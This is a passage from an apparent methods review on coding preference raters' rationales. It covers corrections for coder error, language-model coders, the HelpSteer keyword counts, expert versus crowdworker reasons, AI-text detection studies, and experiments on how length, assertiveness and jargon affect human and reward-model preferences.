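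To estimate the two error rates, the researcher needs a calibration set, which is a sample of rationales coded by both the ordinary coder and a trusted reference, usually experienced people who discuss each case. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested a language model on 164 pairs of comments from scientific reviews. The model's output matched people's judgment on 61 of the 70 pairs they considered similar, a sensitivity of 0.871, and on 91 of the 94 pairs they didn't, a specificity of 0.968.

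The corrected frequency is less certain than the raw one because the error rates are estimated from a small sample. Suppose the 40% in the example comes from 400 rationales, and the error rates come from a separate set with 80 true cases and 120 others. The margin of error is about 5 percentage points before the correction and about 10 after it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. The corrected frequency can even be negative. With the error rates above, an observed 5% would become minus 7%, which means only that the category is too rare for that coder to measure.

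The formula also assumes that the coder's error rates are the same for all raters. Suppose 40% of experts and 40% of crowdworkers describe a check, but the coder recognises 90% of the experts' descriptions and only 60% of the crowdworkers' vaguer ones. With a specificity of 0.9 for both groups, the coder reports a check for 42% of experts and 30% of crowdworkers. Correcting both figures with the average sensitivity of 0.75 gives 49% and 31%, an 18-point gap even though the groups don't differ. A study that compares groups therefore needs a calibration sample from each.

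The corrected estimate also depends on whose labels serve as the reference. In *AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a study of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, the correction reduced a language model's estimate of the share of promotional posts from 23.9% to 15.0%. It reduced the estimate for educational posts from 23.3% to 19.5%, but the corrected estimate would have been 12.7% with one human annotator as the reference and 24.0% with the other. The correction adjusts the model's estimate to match the reference labels, so it can't settle a disagreement about what the category means.

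### Language models as coders

Language models can code thousands of rationales cheaply, and a clear codebook helps them as it helps people. In the study of pushy users, six AI coders agreed with the author's own codes at a kappa of 0.84 to 0.91 when they used the codebook, compared with 0.68 to 0.81 when they used an earlier set of rules on the same transcripts. Older results are less encouraging. GPT-4o placed 58.3% of explanations in the right LiTEx category, while BERT, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on half of the coded explanations, placed 70.2% correctly. Always guessing the most common category would have scored 31.3%. GPT-4o is long out of date, so these figures don't show what current models can do, but they are a reason to test a coder.

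Agreement among AI coders doesn't establish that their codes match human judgment, as the engineering study's report states, because models that share a misreading will agree on it. The kappa of 0.96 in the adviser study measures agreement among three language models. Two were Claude models, and one of those had drafted the codebook. In the engineering study, the three AI coders differed in 41% of cases, and a fourth model settled them.

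A better approach is to decide in advance how closely a model must match people. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), an audit of a chatbot that prompts people to reflect, two people coded a sample of the chatbot's conversations. A model qualified for a code only if its agreement with the human answer key came within 0.05 of the agreement between the two people. One mid-priced model qualified for ten of the twelve codes, and a more capable one qualified for the other two. This rule should also set a minimum for agreement between the people, because if theirs is only 0.50, a model can pass with 0.45.

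It also helps to have the model quote the words it based each code on. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), a survey of software engineering research, the AI coder recorded its supporting evidence, reasoning and confidence, and flagged borderline papers. When the code is for evidence of checking, such a record would let a person quickly see whether the model had found a real test or only the word "checked".

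### Keyword counts in the HelpSteer datasets

Counting words takes the least effort. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) took the 500 most common words in their raters' rationales and picked out those related to each of five qualities. Then, for each quality, they counted the rationales that contained at least one of its words. They also used a language model to label whether each rationale discussed each quality.

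| Quality | Rationales with a keyword (%) | Rationales the AI coder counted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 11.0 | 77.5 |
| Correctness | 12.9 | 61.4 |
| Coherence | 3.5 | 30.3 |
| Complexity | 0.6 | 8.0 |
| Verbosity | 4.0 | 23.6 |

Neither column measures whether raters checked the answers. The 21 words on the correctness list include "accurate", "error" and "wrong", but also "informative", "complete", "information" and "understand". A search for these words would find only the first two of the six invented rationales. It would count "more informative and easier to understand" as a mention of correctness and miss both rationales that contain a calculation, because "right" isn't on the list.

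The AI coder was also given a broad question, about "correctness or completeness". On narrower questions, the same model labeled 63.7% of rationales as discussing how informative the responses were and only 16.0% as discussing how truthful they were, so much of the 61.4% may concern completeness. Assertiveness came up in 0.3% of rationales. Wang and colleagues take the rarity of such stylistic reasons as a sign that their guidelines kept raters focused on substance, but the guidelines may only have given raters the wording for their rationales.

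A year later, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied the same word lists to a larger dataset and repeated the count on the old one. The figures are again percentages of rationales with at least one keyword, except in the last row.

| Quality | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer3 | General | STEM | Code | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 39.2 | 16.5 | 17.2 | 17.7 | 19.6 | 10.5 |
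| Correctness | 67.7 | 49.4 | 49.4 | 62.4 | 55.1 | 41.9 |
| Coherence | 66.5 | 49.5 | 50.0 | 56.5 | 54.0 | 39.1 |
| Complexity | 17.1 | 9.2 | 8.6 | 10.7 | 12.5 | 6.0 |
| Verbosity | 46.5 | 31.2 | 31.3 | 33.5 | 38.0 | 21.7 |
| Mean length (characters) | 483 | 215 | 228 | 223 | 247 | 144 |

For HelpSteer2, the correctness figure is 12.9% in the 2024 paper and 67.7% in the 2025 paper, although both counted the same words. The 2024 count used one rationale per comparison (6,618), while the 2025 count appears to have used all 24,698, since the average length in its table matches the full set. But rationales in the two sets are almost equally long, so the change of sample is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference. The 2025 figure is much closer to the AI coder's 61.4%, which suggests an error or a different way of counting in 2024. The 2025 figures are therefore the better choice for both datasets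 when comparing them.

Every quality appears less often in HelpSteer3, whose raters had to justify their choice in one or two sentences. Shorter texts alone would produce a drop. If correctness words occurred at random and at a constant rate, cutting the average length from 483 to 215 characters would reduce the share of rationales containing them from 67.7% to about 40%, but the actual share is 49.4%. Raters who are short of space may still mention accuracy and leave out other points, but the comparison can't establish this because much else changed between the datasets.

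HelpSteer3 raters also wrote a separate explanation of 50 to 250 words about how helpful each response was, which may be why the use of words about helpfulness fell the most. They had to open each justification with a set phrase stating which response was better and by how much, which left less space for the rest. The general and STEM prompts came from a newer collection of user conversations, and 17 models wrote the responses. STEM raters needed a relevant degree, and programmers needed work experience. A second company supplied the multilingual raters.

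Comparisons within HelpSteer3 are somewhat safer. STEM and general rationales are almost the same length and came through the same company, yet 62.4% of the STEM rationales contain a correctness word, compared with 49.4% of the general ones. Accuracy probably matters more for science questions than for stories, though the two subsets also had different raters. The verbosity figure is high in the code subset because the guidelines for those raters included considering whether the code had enough comments.

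### The same label for different reasons

Preference rationales are rarely coded carefully, so the best evidence on how loosely labels and reasons are connected comes from natural language inference, a task in which people choose a label and explain it but don't compare responses. LiTEx coded three explanations of the same label for each of 1,002 items. For 613 items (61.2%), the explanations fell into more than one category. Coding errors can't explain much of this variation, since two coders reached a kappa of 0.86 on a separate sample. However, the writers had been given the label they explained rather than choosing it themselves.

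Hong and colleagues studied people who explained their own labels. In one item, the premise gives a man's phone number as (202) 512-8581 and the hypothesis says that he can be reached at (555) 512-8581. Two raters judged the hypothesis false. One noted that the numbers don't match. The other acknowledged that he might have several numbers, but thought the 202 number was probably his only contact because it was connected to his business.

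In one of the two collections, when all four raters agreed on the label, any two of their explanations fell into the same category 62% of the time. When they split across all three labels, this fell only to 54%. In the other collection, it fell from 76% to 50%. Explanations fell into different categories partly because raters had different habits. In the first collection, one rater relied on general knowledge about how the world works in 54% of explanations and another in 16%, although they labeled largely the same items.

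A rater can also keep a label and change the reason for it. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had people judge a hypothesis against a written premise and later against the photograph that the premise described. They compared 850 pairs of explanations, each pair from one person. Only the reason changed in 157 pairs, only the label in 14, both in 414, and neither in 234. The remaining 31 were mostly too brief or generic to classify. A second coder agreed on 89.1% of a sample of 101 pairs, with a kappa of 0.74.

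Of the 391 pairs with an unchanged label, 40% had a new reason. One person judged a hypothesis about a girl false both times, first because she was playing in the text instead of learning something, then because her parents weren't in the picture. The researchers coded only items on which the pattern of disagreement had changed between text and image, so the 40% isn't a general rate. The photograph also gave people new evidence, so the result doesn't mean that their reasons are unstable. But a developer who rewrites a response in a plainer tone and finds that raters still choose it would likewise have to collect and code new rationales to learn whether their reason is the same.

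## What coded reasons have shown about experts and crowdworkers

In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) tested the expectation that experts check what an answer claims and crowdworkers go by how it looks. They coded the reasons both groups gave for preferring one long answer to another. The results fit the expectation, but the two groups did such different tasks that only some of the conclusions hold up.

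### Experts in seven fields

Xu and colleagues used the freelancing site Upwork to hire 13 experts in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, computing and history. Each had at least a bachelor's degree in their field. The questions came from two Reddit forums, one for simple explanations and one for history. In 75 of the 140 answer pairs, one answer came from GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, and the other from a Reddit user. In the remaining 65, Reddit users wrote both answers.

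In each of 260 judgments, the experts picked the better answer, said whether the choice was difficult, and explained their choice in a paragraph. Each judgment took 15 to 30 minutes and paid $3.25, or $6.50 to $13 an hour. Averaged over the seven fields, the experts preferred GPT-3's answer to the human one 62% of the time, ranging from 90% in economics and law to 24% in history.

The researchers took the crowdworkers' rationales from comments that raters had written for OpenAI's WebGPT project. They drew 50 rationales at random from each group, all from comparisons between a model's answer and a person's. They coded each one for nine aspects: factuality, completeness, relevance, ease of understanding, structure, grammar, use of examples, specificity and conciseness. They also marked which aspects had decided the choice.

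Experts mentioned factuality 36 times and crowdworkers 20 times. Completeness was decisive 12 times for experts and 6 times for crowdworkers. Crowdworkers were much more likely than experts to base their choice on conciseness or specificity. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups, and it was decisive about equally often in each. Xu and colleagues concluded that experts are better judges of factuality and that non-experts focus on surface-level properties.

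### How far the comparison holds

The two groups differed in much more than expertise.

| | Experts | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Reddit posts from seven fields | A different set |
| Model that wrote the answers | GPT-3, without a search engine | WebGPT, with web sources |
| Written reason | Required | Optional |
| Guidance on the reason | A list of points to compare | Steps for comparing answers |
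| Average length of reason | 174 words | 46 words |
| Main way to check a claim | Own knowledge | Documents supplied with the answer |

The experts' form probably explains some of what they mentioned. It had them compare the answers on several points where relevant, including whether each answer covered the whole question, was easy to follow, and contained factual errors. They had to quote any factual error, explain it, and give a reference if they could. The list didn't include specificity, and its closest item to conciseness was about irrelevant information. An expert following this list would mention factuality even if she had chosen the answer for its clarity.

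Length alone could explain the gap in mentions of factuality. If the crowdworkers had written 174 words and kept mentioning factuality at the same rate per word, about 86% of their rationales would have mentioned it, compared with the experts' actual 72%. This calculation is crude, since people often put their main point first and add little afterwards, but it shows that the 36 and the 20 can't be compared directly.

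The counts of decisive aspects are less sensitive to length, because a longer rationale doesn't usually contain more deciding reasons. But the counts are small, and with 50 rationales in each group, a difference of 12 to 6 could easily arise by chance. The expert rationales also came from at most 13 people, so several of them may reflect one person's habits.

The examples give firmer evidence that the two groups checked facts in different ways. An expert faulted an answer about blood clots because blood thinners can't break clots down. A crowdworker faulted a chemistry answer for calling pi bonds the weakest bonds, when its sources supported only the claim that they are weaker than sigma bonds. Both raters tested a particular claim, but the crowdworker's method of checking it against the sources wouldn't work for an answer without any.

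The finding that ease of understanding matters also holds up fairly well. Both groups' instructions drew attention to it, but also to factual support, which decided fewer choices. The result may not extend to other kinds of questions, since many of these came from a forum where people ask for simple explanations.

The study's findings on disagreement among experts don't depend on the comparison between groups, because the experts judged the same pairs using the same form. Two physics experts read two answers about how a loudspeaker produces several frequencies at once. One rejected an answer's analogy with ocean waves because sound waves are longitudinal, meaning the air moves back and forth along the direction of travel. The other chose that answer because the analogy was easy to picture. Kappa among experts ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. An expert's preference label therefore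 doesn't reliably indicate which answer is more accurate, even when the expert knows.

### Do crowdworkers reward length?

Crowdworkers often chose an answer for its conciseness, and one praised an answer as "much more concise" than the other. But they also chose answers for their specificity, which usually takes more words, and another crowdworker rejected an answer as "overly brief and simplistic". These reasons complicate the claim that raters simply reward length.

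Xu and colleagues also measured how often the longer answer won.

| Judgments | Longer answer preferred |
|---|---|
| Experts, all pairs | 68% |
| WebGPT raters, model against human | 52% |
| WebGPT raters, model against model | 57% |

The coded crowd rationales came from the kind of comparison in the second row, where length made almost no difference to the overall choice, so the crowdworkers' remarks about conciseness don't show that they generally chose short answers. The experts were less likely to base their choice on conciseness and chose the longer answer about two times in three. They may have been rewarding completeness rather than length itself, since an answer that covers more of the question tends to be longer.

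Some experts prefer short answers for professional reasons. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare two OpenAI models' answers to 25 questions in their field. The experts explained their overall choice and their choices on two narrower questions, such as which answer was more accurate. The researchers grouped these explanations into themes but didn't count them.

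Accuracy was a consistent theme. A dietitian objected to a misleading statement about carbohydrates, and a psychologist called an answer harmful because it suggested a diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. But the experts also wanted plain language and little filler. One psychologist chose an answer that was "short, sweet, and to the point" because too much information might needlessly worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. If coders classified every mention of conciseness as a surface feature, they would group this clinical judgment with a tired rater's wish for less to read, so they also need to record why a rater wanted a short answer, if she says.

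Szymanski and colleagues later recruited ten lay users for each field to judge the same pairs, but asked them only which answer was better overall, so their reasons can't be compared with the experts'. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) partly fills this gap by comparing the criteria that lay users and experts wrote for judging answers about nutrition and mathematics teaching. Lay users put more emphasis on layout and ease of understanding than experts did, with criteria such as clear headings and bullet points. However, the criteria people write for an evaluation may not be what decides their choice between two answers.

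In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) studied raters' choices instead of their stated reasons. They scored answers automatically on nine qualities similar to those in the 2023 codebook, then fitted a statistical model to about 5,000 human preferences. Coherence and completeness predicted the choices best, while factuality and conciseness had a moderate influence. This roughly agrees with the earlier finding about ease of understanding. However, they pooled experts with other raters, and about 70% of the sample came from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. Automatic factuality scores also contain errors, which may make factuality look less influential than it was.

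### Two groups judging the same pairs

A fairer comparison gives both groups the same pairs and asks both for a reason. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) did this with short literary passages. Its 28 expert readers came from graduate programmes in creative writing, and its 516 general readers had college degrees. Each pair contained one passage by a trained writer and one by a language model, both imitating the same well-known author. Readers chose without knowing which was which, and had to justify their choice in two or three sentences, using evidence from the text.

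When the models worked from instructions and sample passages, experts judged the AI passage better written about a quarter of the time, and general readers about 57% of the time. After the researchers trained a model on each author's complete works, the figures rose to 58% for experts and 70% for general readers. The two groups therefore disagreed about the same passages, which the 2023 comparison could not show.

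To explain the difference, Chakrabarty and colleagues measured features of the text. Experts tended to reject passages that software could recognise as AI-written, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that tendency. General readers did not share it. In the comparisons with instructed models, they also agreed with each other very little about quality (kappa of 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the experts). The most common reason among general readers would thus come from a group whose members mostly wanted different things. Since literary quality has no answer key, the result doesn't show that either group was mistaken.

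*HEART* (2026) applied one codebook to the reasons that people and language models gave for choosing between replies in emotional-support conversations. When people and models preferred the same reply, they matched on whether they mentioned a given theme 68% of the time. This figure includes themes that neither mentioned, so it could be fairly high even if they seldom gave the same reason. The models also had a scoring guide that the people didn't see.

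It also matters which pairs raters are asked about. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) collected programmers' reasons for preferring one piece of code to another, but only when the preference was slight. The 26 experts explained their preferences on 514 code pairs. Their reasons can show what decides close calls, but they are a poor guide to strong preferences, which may have quite different reasons.

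### Good choices without the expected reason

A rater can choose the correct answer without giving the reason that makes it correct. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) showed 100 adults in Bangalore pairs of scripted medical chatbot conversations about a cold, a child's diarrhoea and a headache. Both chatbots in a pair reached the same diagnosis, but one followed medical guidelines and the other recommended the unnecessary antibiotic, antidiarrhoeal or injection that many Indian patients expect. Participants said which chatbot's advice they would accept and why.

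Overall, 54 participants preferred the chatbot that overprescribed and 46 preferred the one that followed the guidelines. Only two participants gave the medical reason for refusing antibiotics, that they don't work on viral infections. The others who preferred the chatbot that followed the guidelines may have had good reasons too, and the question of antibiotics came up only in the conversation about a cold. Still, someone who saw only the labels might credit many of them with medical knowledge they never mentioned.

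Participants gave three kinds of reasons for preferring the overprescribing chatbot. They wanted a visible treatment instead of advice to rest, had taken such medicines before and recovered, or thought the chatbot sounded like their doctor. The second is a kind of check against experience, but a misleading one, because people usually recover from colds anyway. The third is closer to a heuristic. Some participants also called this chatbot smarter or more empathetic, although the conversations were almost identical apart from the treatment. They may have liked the advice first and then attributed these qualities to the chatbot.

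The researchers broke down participants' choices by education, but not their reasons. Among participants with a degree, 64% preferred the guideline chatbot, compared with 28% of those who had left education by the end of school. The difference could reflect medical knowledge, trust in official advice or different experiences with doctors. Coding each group's reasons separately would help distinguish these explanations.

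Raghunath and colleagues then showed 100 new participants a version of the guideline chatbot that briefly explained why the usual medicine was unsuitable, and this time 85 preferred it. One participant who favoured it said that an explanation let them think about whether the treatment was wrong, and another said that it showed the chatbot was educated. A code that recorded only "gives an explanation" would treat these comments alike, even though the first participant used the explanation to assess the advice and the second took its presence as a sign of competence.

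Raters with relevant knowledge can still miss errors. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, had 12 programmers compare answers by an early version of ChatGPT with human answers from Stack Overflow, a forum for programming questions. The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answers 35% of the time and overlooked the misinformation in them 39% of the time. When asked why they had preferred wrong answers, they mentioned that the answers were comprehensive and well articulated.

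Comprehensiveness is an ambiguous reason here, as detail was in the jacket example. In a larger sample, Kabir and colleagues found incorrect information in 52% of answers from a 2023 version of ChatGPT. The programmers still preferred the human answers overall, so fluent writing usually wasn't enough to make them choose ChatGPT's. Since only 12 programmers took part, the percentages from their responses are also imprecise.

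### Telling human writing from AI writing

Some of the most careful coding of raters' reasons comes from asking them to decide whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Unlike preferences, these judgments have a known right answer, so researchers can see which reasons go with mistakes.

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people to judge whether articles were written by AI, highlight clues and write a paragraph explaining each decision. Four participants who rarely used language models, or didn't use them for writing, identified 57% of the AI articles but also mislabeled about half of the human ones as AI. Five experts, who often used them for writing, identified 93% of the AI articles and mislabeled about 4% of the human ones. The two groups had similar average confidence, at 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5. Across 300 articles,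 a majority vote of the five experts was wrong only once.

The experts relied heavily on surface features, mentioning vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36% and grammar in 25%. The less experienced group also looked at vocabulary, but took any fancy or unusual word as a sign of AI, while the experts knew which words the models of the time overused, such as "crucial". The less experienced participants also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, when the reverse was true. Sorting explanations only by these broad categories would therefore hide the difference between good and poor judges. A single code for vocabulary, for example, would combine a reliable clue with a misleading one.

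The explanations also showed why one expert, who had identified at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three rounds, started to fail. In the fourth round, the articles came from o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model that used contractions and colloquial language, and the expert took this informality as a sign of a human author. The expert's success rate fell to 17%, then to zero when the researchers instructed the model to sound more human. Meanwhile, the share of the expert's explanations that mentioned formality rose from none to 67% and then 83%. A developer monitoring preference raters could look for similar changes when a new model starts writing the responses.

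Earlier studies used people without special experience. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, had 780 crowdworkers judge stories, news articles and recipes. Those asked to tell GPT-3's writing from a person's were right 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers coded 150 of their comments. About 47% of the codes concerned form, such as spelling or style, 25% content, and 28% what the rater believed machines could do.

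Another group first practised on three examples, seeing the correct answer and an explanation after each. Comments about content doubled to 50% of the codes and those about form fell to 33%, but accuracy rose only to 55%. The training changed what people commented on much more than how well they judged. Similarly, if preference raters gave better reasons after training, that would be weak evidence that their labels had improved.

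Clark and colleagues noticed that raters cited the same features for opposite verdicts, with spelling mistakes making some suspect a machine and others a person. In *Automatic Generation of Explainability Requirements and Software Explanations From User Reviews* (2025), 14 users chose between explanations written by ChatGPT and by people. Correctness and relevance were the most common deciding criteria, with 58 mentions each, but here too the criteria people cited didn't differ systematically with which explanation they preferred. To interpret a criterion, a coder has to record which response the rater thought it favoured and what in the text led her to think so.

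Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, compared people's stated reasons with their judgments. Across six experiments, 4,600 people judged whether AI had written profiles like those on dating, job and home-rental sites. In the main experiments, they were right 50 to 52% of the time. Halfway through, the researchers asked each participant to explain one judgment. Of these explanations, 40% mentioned content, 28% grammar and 24% tone. In the 2021 study, form had come up more often than content, but the two studies used different texts and codebooks, so neither set of percentages is a general estimate of what people notice.

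The researchers then measured features of the profiles, with help from a separate group of 1,300 crowdworkers who marked problems such as repetition. They estimated how each feature changed the odds that participants would call a profile AI-written and the odds that the profile was AI-written.

| Feature of the profile | Odds that people called it AI-written | Odds that it was AI-written |
|---|---|---|
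| Nonsensical content | 10.5% higher | 23% higher |
| Repetition | 8% higher | 47% higher |
| Grammatical problems | 5% higher | 15% lower |

Participants relied too little on repetition, which was a good clue, and on average took grammatical problems as evidence for the wrong answer. A simple rule that flagged a profile if at least a third of a separate group of crowdworkers had called it nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time. So crowdworkers could detect useful signs when Jakesch and colleagues asked about them directly, although people did little better than chance when asked for an overall verdict. For preference labels, this favours asking raters narrow questions about each response, as long as the questions concern things that matter.

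### When the expert is wrong

Comparisons between experts and crowdworkers can also mislead if they assume the expert is right. For *Crowd vs. Expert*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) collected about 25,000 crowd judgments on whether documents were relevant to a search topic, each with a rationale. Trained assessors had already judged the documents, which came from the 2014 round of TREC, a long-running series of tests for search engines.

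The researchers read the rationales when the crowdworker and the assessor disagreed, and sorted the causes of disagreement into subjective and objective. Many of the crowdworkers' judgments were reasonable, and in many cases the original assessor had made the error. Without the rationales, a quality check against the assessors' labels would have counted those disagreements as the crowdworkers' mistakes.

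## Whether length, fluency and assertiveness really drive the labels

The reasons raters give can differ from the reasons that influenced their choices, so counting the rationales that mention a surface feature can't establish how much that feature influences the labels. A researcher also has to find out how raters' choices change when the feature changes.

### Two ways to measure a feature's influence

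An experiment can test this by varying a single surface feature while correctness stays fixed. In the jacket example, half the raters, chosen at random, could see response A as it stands, with "definitely cost 96 dollars", while the other half see a version with "probably cost about 96 dollars". If the first group picks A clearly more often, the change of wording caused the difference. It is hard to change only the surface feature, because a longer version of an answer tends to contain more information, and "probably about 96" is a slightly different claim from "definitely 96".

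The other way is to regress choices that raters have already made on the differences between the responses. The researcher scores both responses in every pair for correctness, length and assertiveness, subtracts B's scores from A's, and fits a logistic model:

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma(\beta_c \Delta_c + \beta_l \Delta_l + \beta_a \Delta_a)$$

Here $\Delta_c$, $\Delta_l$ and $\Delta_a$ are the differences in correctness, length and assertiveness between the two responses. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward gap split into three parts. Each coefficient $\beta$ measures how strongly choices are associated with one feature when the responses are equal on the other two.

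As an invented example, suppose a correct response scores 1 and a wrong one 0, assertiveness runs from 1 to 5, and the fitted coefficients are 0.8 for correctness and 0.5 per step of assertiveness. If A is right, B is wrong and they are otherwise alike, raters choose A with probability $\sigma(0.8)$, or 69%. Making B one step more assertive lowers this to 57%, and two steps lower it to 45%, so most raters choose the wrong answer. B's extra assertiveness offsets its error at 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 steps.

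A regression coefficient is reliable only if the scores used to estimate it are accurate. If the scorer misses half of the errors, many pairs in which one response is more accurate enter the regression as ties on correctness. The coefficient for correctness is then too small, and the regression attributes part of the effect of correctness to any feature that tends to accompany correct answers. Many regressions omit correctness because nobody has established which answers are right.

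### Factual errors in assertive text

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran an early and influential test of whether assertiveness affects raters' judgments. They first asked crowdworkers to mark 900 texts for ten kinds of error, such as repetition, factual mistakes and refusing a reasonable request. Most of the texts came from language models. Other crowdworkers scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

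Refusals lowered the scores most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of information in the prompt lowered them much less. But crowdworkers had also marked the errors, so the small penalty for factual errors could mean that people forgive them or fail to notice them.

An attention check suggests that the error marks were unreliable. Hosking and colleagues included some responses written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, although the researchers had told them to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that a bad first impression affected the other judgments.

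In the main experiment, the researchers added hidden instructions to the prompts of five language models. One instruction was to sound cautious and uncertain, as if the model didn't know the topic, and another was to sound authoritative and persuasive. Two more were to use simple words, as if for a child, or complex language and technical terms. The models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to advice, 1,500 texts in all. One group of crowdworkers scored quality, a second marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity, with no one allowed in more than one group.

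Telling a model to sound sure might also make it commit more errors, so the authors marked 300 examples for each type of error themselves and used their own marks as the reference. They excluded refusals, which the cautious instruction had raised from 3.5% to 24%. These are the percentages of texts marked as containing a factual error.

| Hidden instruction | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the authors |
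|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |
| Simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| Complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 |

Crowdworkers marked factual errors a little more than half as often as the authors did in cautious text, but about an eleventh as often in assertive text. As the tone became more assertive, the crowdworkers' rate fell and the authors' rate rose. The same happened with misrepresented information. Crowdworkers marked it in 8.5% of cautious texts and 2.6% of assertive ones, while the authors marked it in 14.6% and 19.3%.

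The authors' error rates in the right-hand column are imprecise. Dividing 300 examples among five settings leaves about 60 in each, so each rate rests on 15 errors or fewer. It is therefore uncertain whether the assertive texts contained more errors than the cautious ones. But for crowdworkers to have been equally alert in both, the assertive texts would need to contain far fewer errors, and the authors marked more errors in them.

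Two other doubts are harder to dismiss. The authors acknowledge that their marks aren't strictly unbiased, because they knew what they were looking for. The cautious texts also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong, so tone wasn't the only difference. The experiment compares error rates across different texts, which is weaker evidence than showing people the same error in two tones.

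The instructions asked crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 per pair, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so the typical worker spent less than three minutes reading a prompt and two responses and looking for seven kinds of error in each response. Few of them can have looked up many facts, and raters are most likely to rely on a confident tone when they don't check.

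Complexity had no such effect. Crowdworkers marked factual errors about equally often in simple and complex text, and their rate was closer to the authors' rate when the text was complex. But they overlooked repetition in complex text, marking it in 3.2% of cases, while the authors marked it in 15.2%.

### Why the correlations do not show a cause

Hosking and colleagues also found that quality scores correlated strongly with assertiveness (0.68) and somewhat less with complexity (0.53). People may give higher scores because a text sounds sure. But the same correlation would appear if good answers seem more assertive because they get to the point. The question's wording makes this second explanation more likely, because raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" a response was, and a persuasive answer is often a good one.

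The hidden instructions could also have changed both qualities at once. When the researchers gave one model the cautious instruction and asked it how to make sloe gin, it replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin. That answer is hesitant, but it also answers a different question, so a rater who ignored tone would still give it a low score.

The average scores for each instruction are a better guide than the correlations, because the researchers chose the instructions. Asking for an assertive or complex style raised the scores only slightly. Asking for caution produced the lowest scores, no doubt partly because of answers like the one about gin. So the experiment is fairly good evidence that assertiveness makes hurried crowdworkers miss errors, and weaker evidence that it makes them like a response much more.

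### Rewriting the same answer

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) came closer to varying one feature at a time. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o make an answer longer but "change *nothing* else", then shorten the long version again, so that neither answer in a pair had the advantage of being the original. They did the same for list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness, with 100 pairs for each feature. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves. For the other features, three crowdworkers compared each pair and the majority decided.

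People mostly disliked padding and jargon. In the 89 pairs with a clear majority, they chose the longer answer 33.7% of the time and the one with more jargon 20.9% of the time. Reward models chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time and the one with more jargon 47.5% of the time. The two differed little on lists. Reward models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, and people did so about equally often.

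Reward models score jargon more highly than people do, and their training data may help explain why. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from that data. When only one response contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. Technical terms in ordinary responses often come with real expertise, and a reward model can't easily tell whether the jargon or the expertise led to the label. When the researchers added unnecessary jargon to an answer, people disliked it. A regression on the ordinary comparisons would have given jargon a small positive coefficient and would not have revealed this dislike.

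However, these raters worked under unusual conditions. They had to justify every choice, and the researchers warned in the instructions that they would not accept submissions "lacking sufficient detail or care". The raters had all passed a test for AI tasks and could judge at most three pairs per study. Someone labelling her two-hundredth pair of the day, without having to explain her choices, might be more easily impressed by a long answer. The study had no label-only condition, so the 33.7% may partly reflect the demand for a justification.

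The rewriting wasn't perfect either. In the paper's own example, a short sentence on the benefits of exercise becomes a long one that mentions half an hour of jogging a day and the stress hormone cortisol. The long version contains more information but is much stiffer, so people who rejected such answers may have objected to the style rather than the length.

### Length in ordinary choices

The results for length look different when people compare ordinary responses. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) analysed 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous models. A language model marked which response in each pair was more verbose, confident, factually correct and so on, and the researchers compared these marks with the visitors' choices.

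A trait's strength is kappa multiplied by the share of pairs in which the responses differ on that trait. Structured formatting had a strength of 0.17, verbosity 0.16, factual correctness 0.11 and confident statements 0.10. Acknowledging limits or uncertainty had a strength of -0.05, so visitors tended to choose against it. If one response in every pair had been more verbose, a strength of 0.16 would mean that visitors chose the more verbose response 58% of the time.

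A trait that seldom differs between responses gets a low strength however much people care about it, so these figures don't mean that verbosity matters more to people than correctness. If only 15% of pairs differed in correctness, a strength of 0.11 would mean that people chose the more correct response in 87% of those pairs. The researchers also compared each trait with people's choices separately, so verbosity's strength partly reflects the examples and detail that long answers contain.

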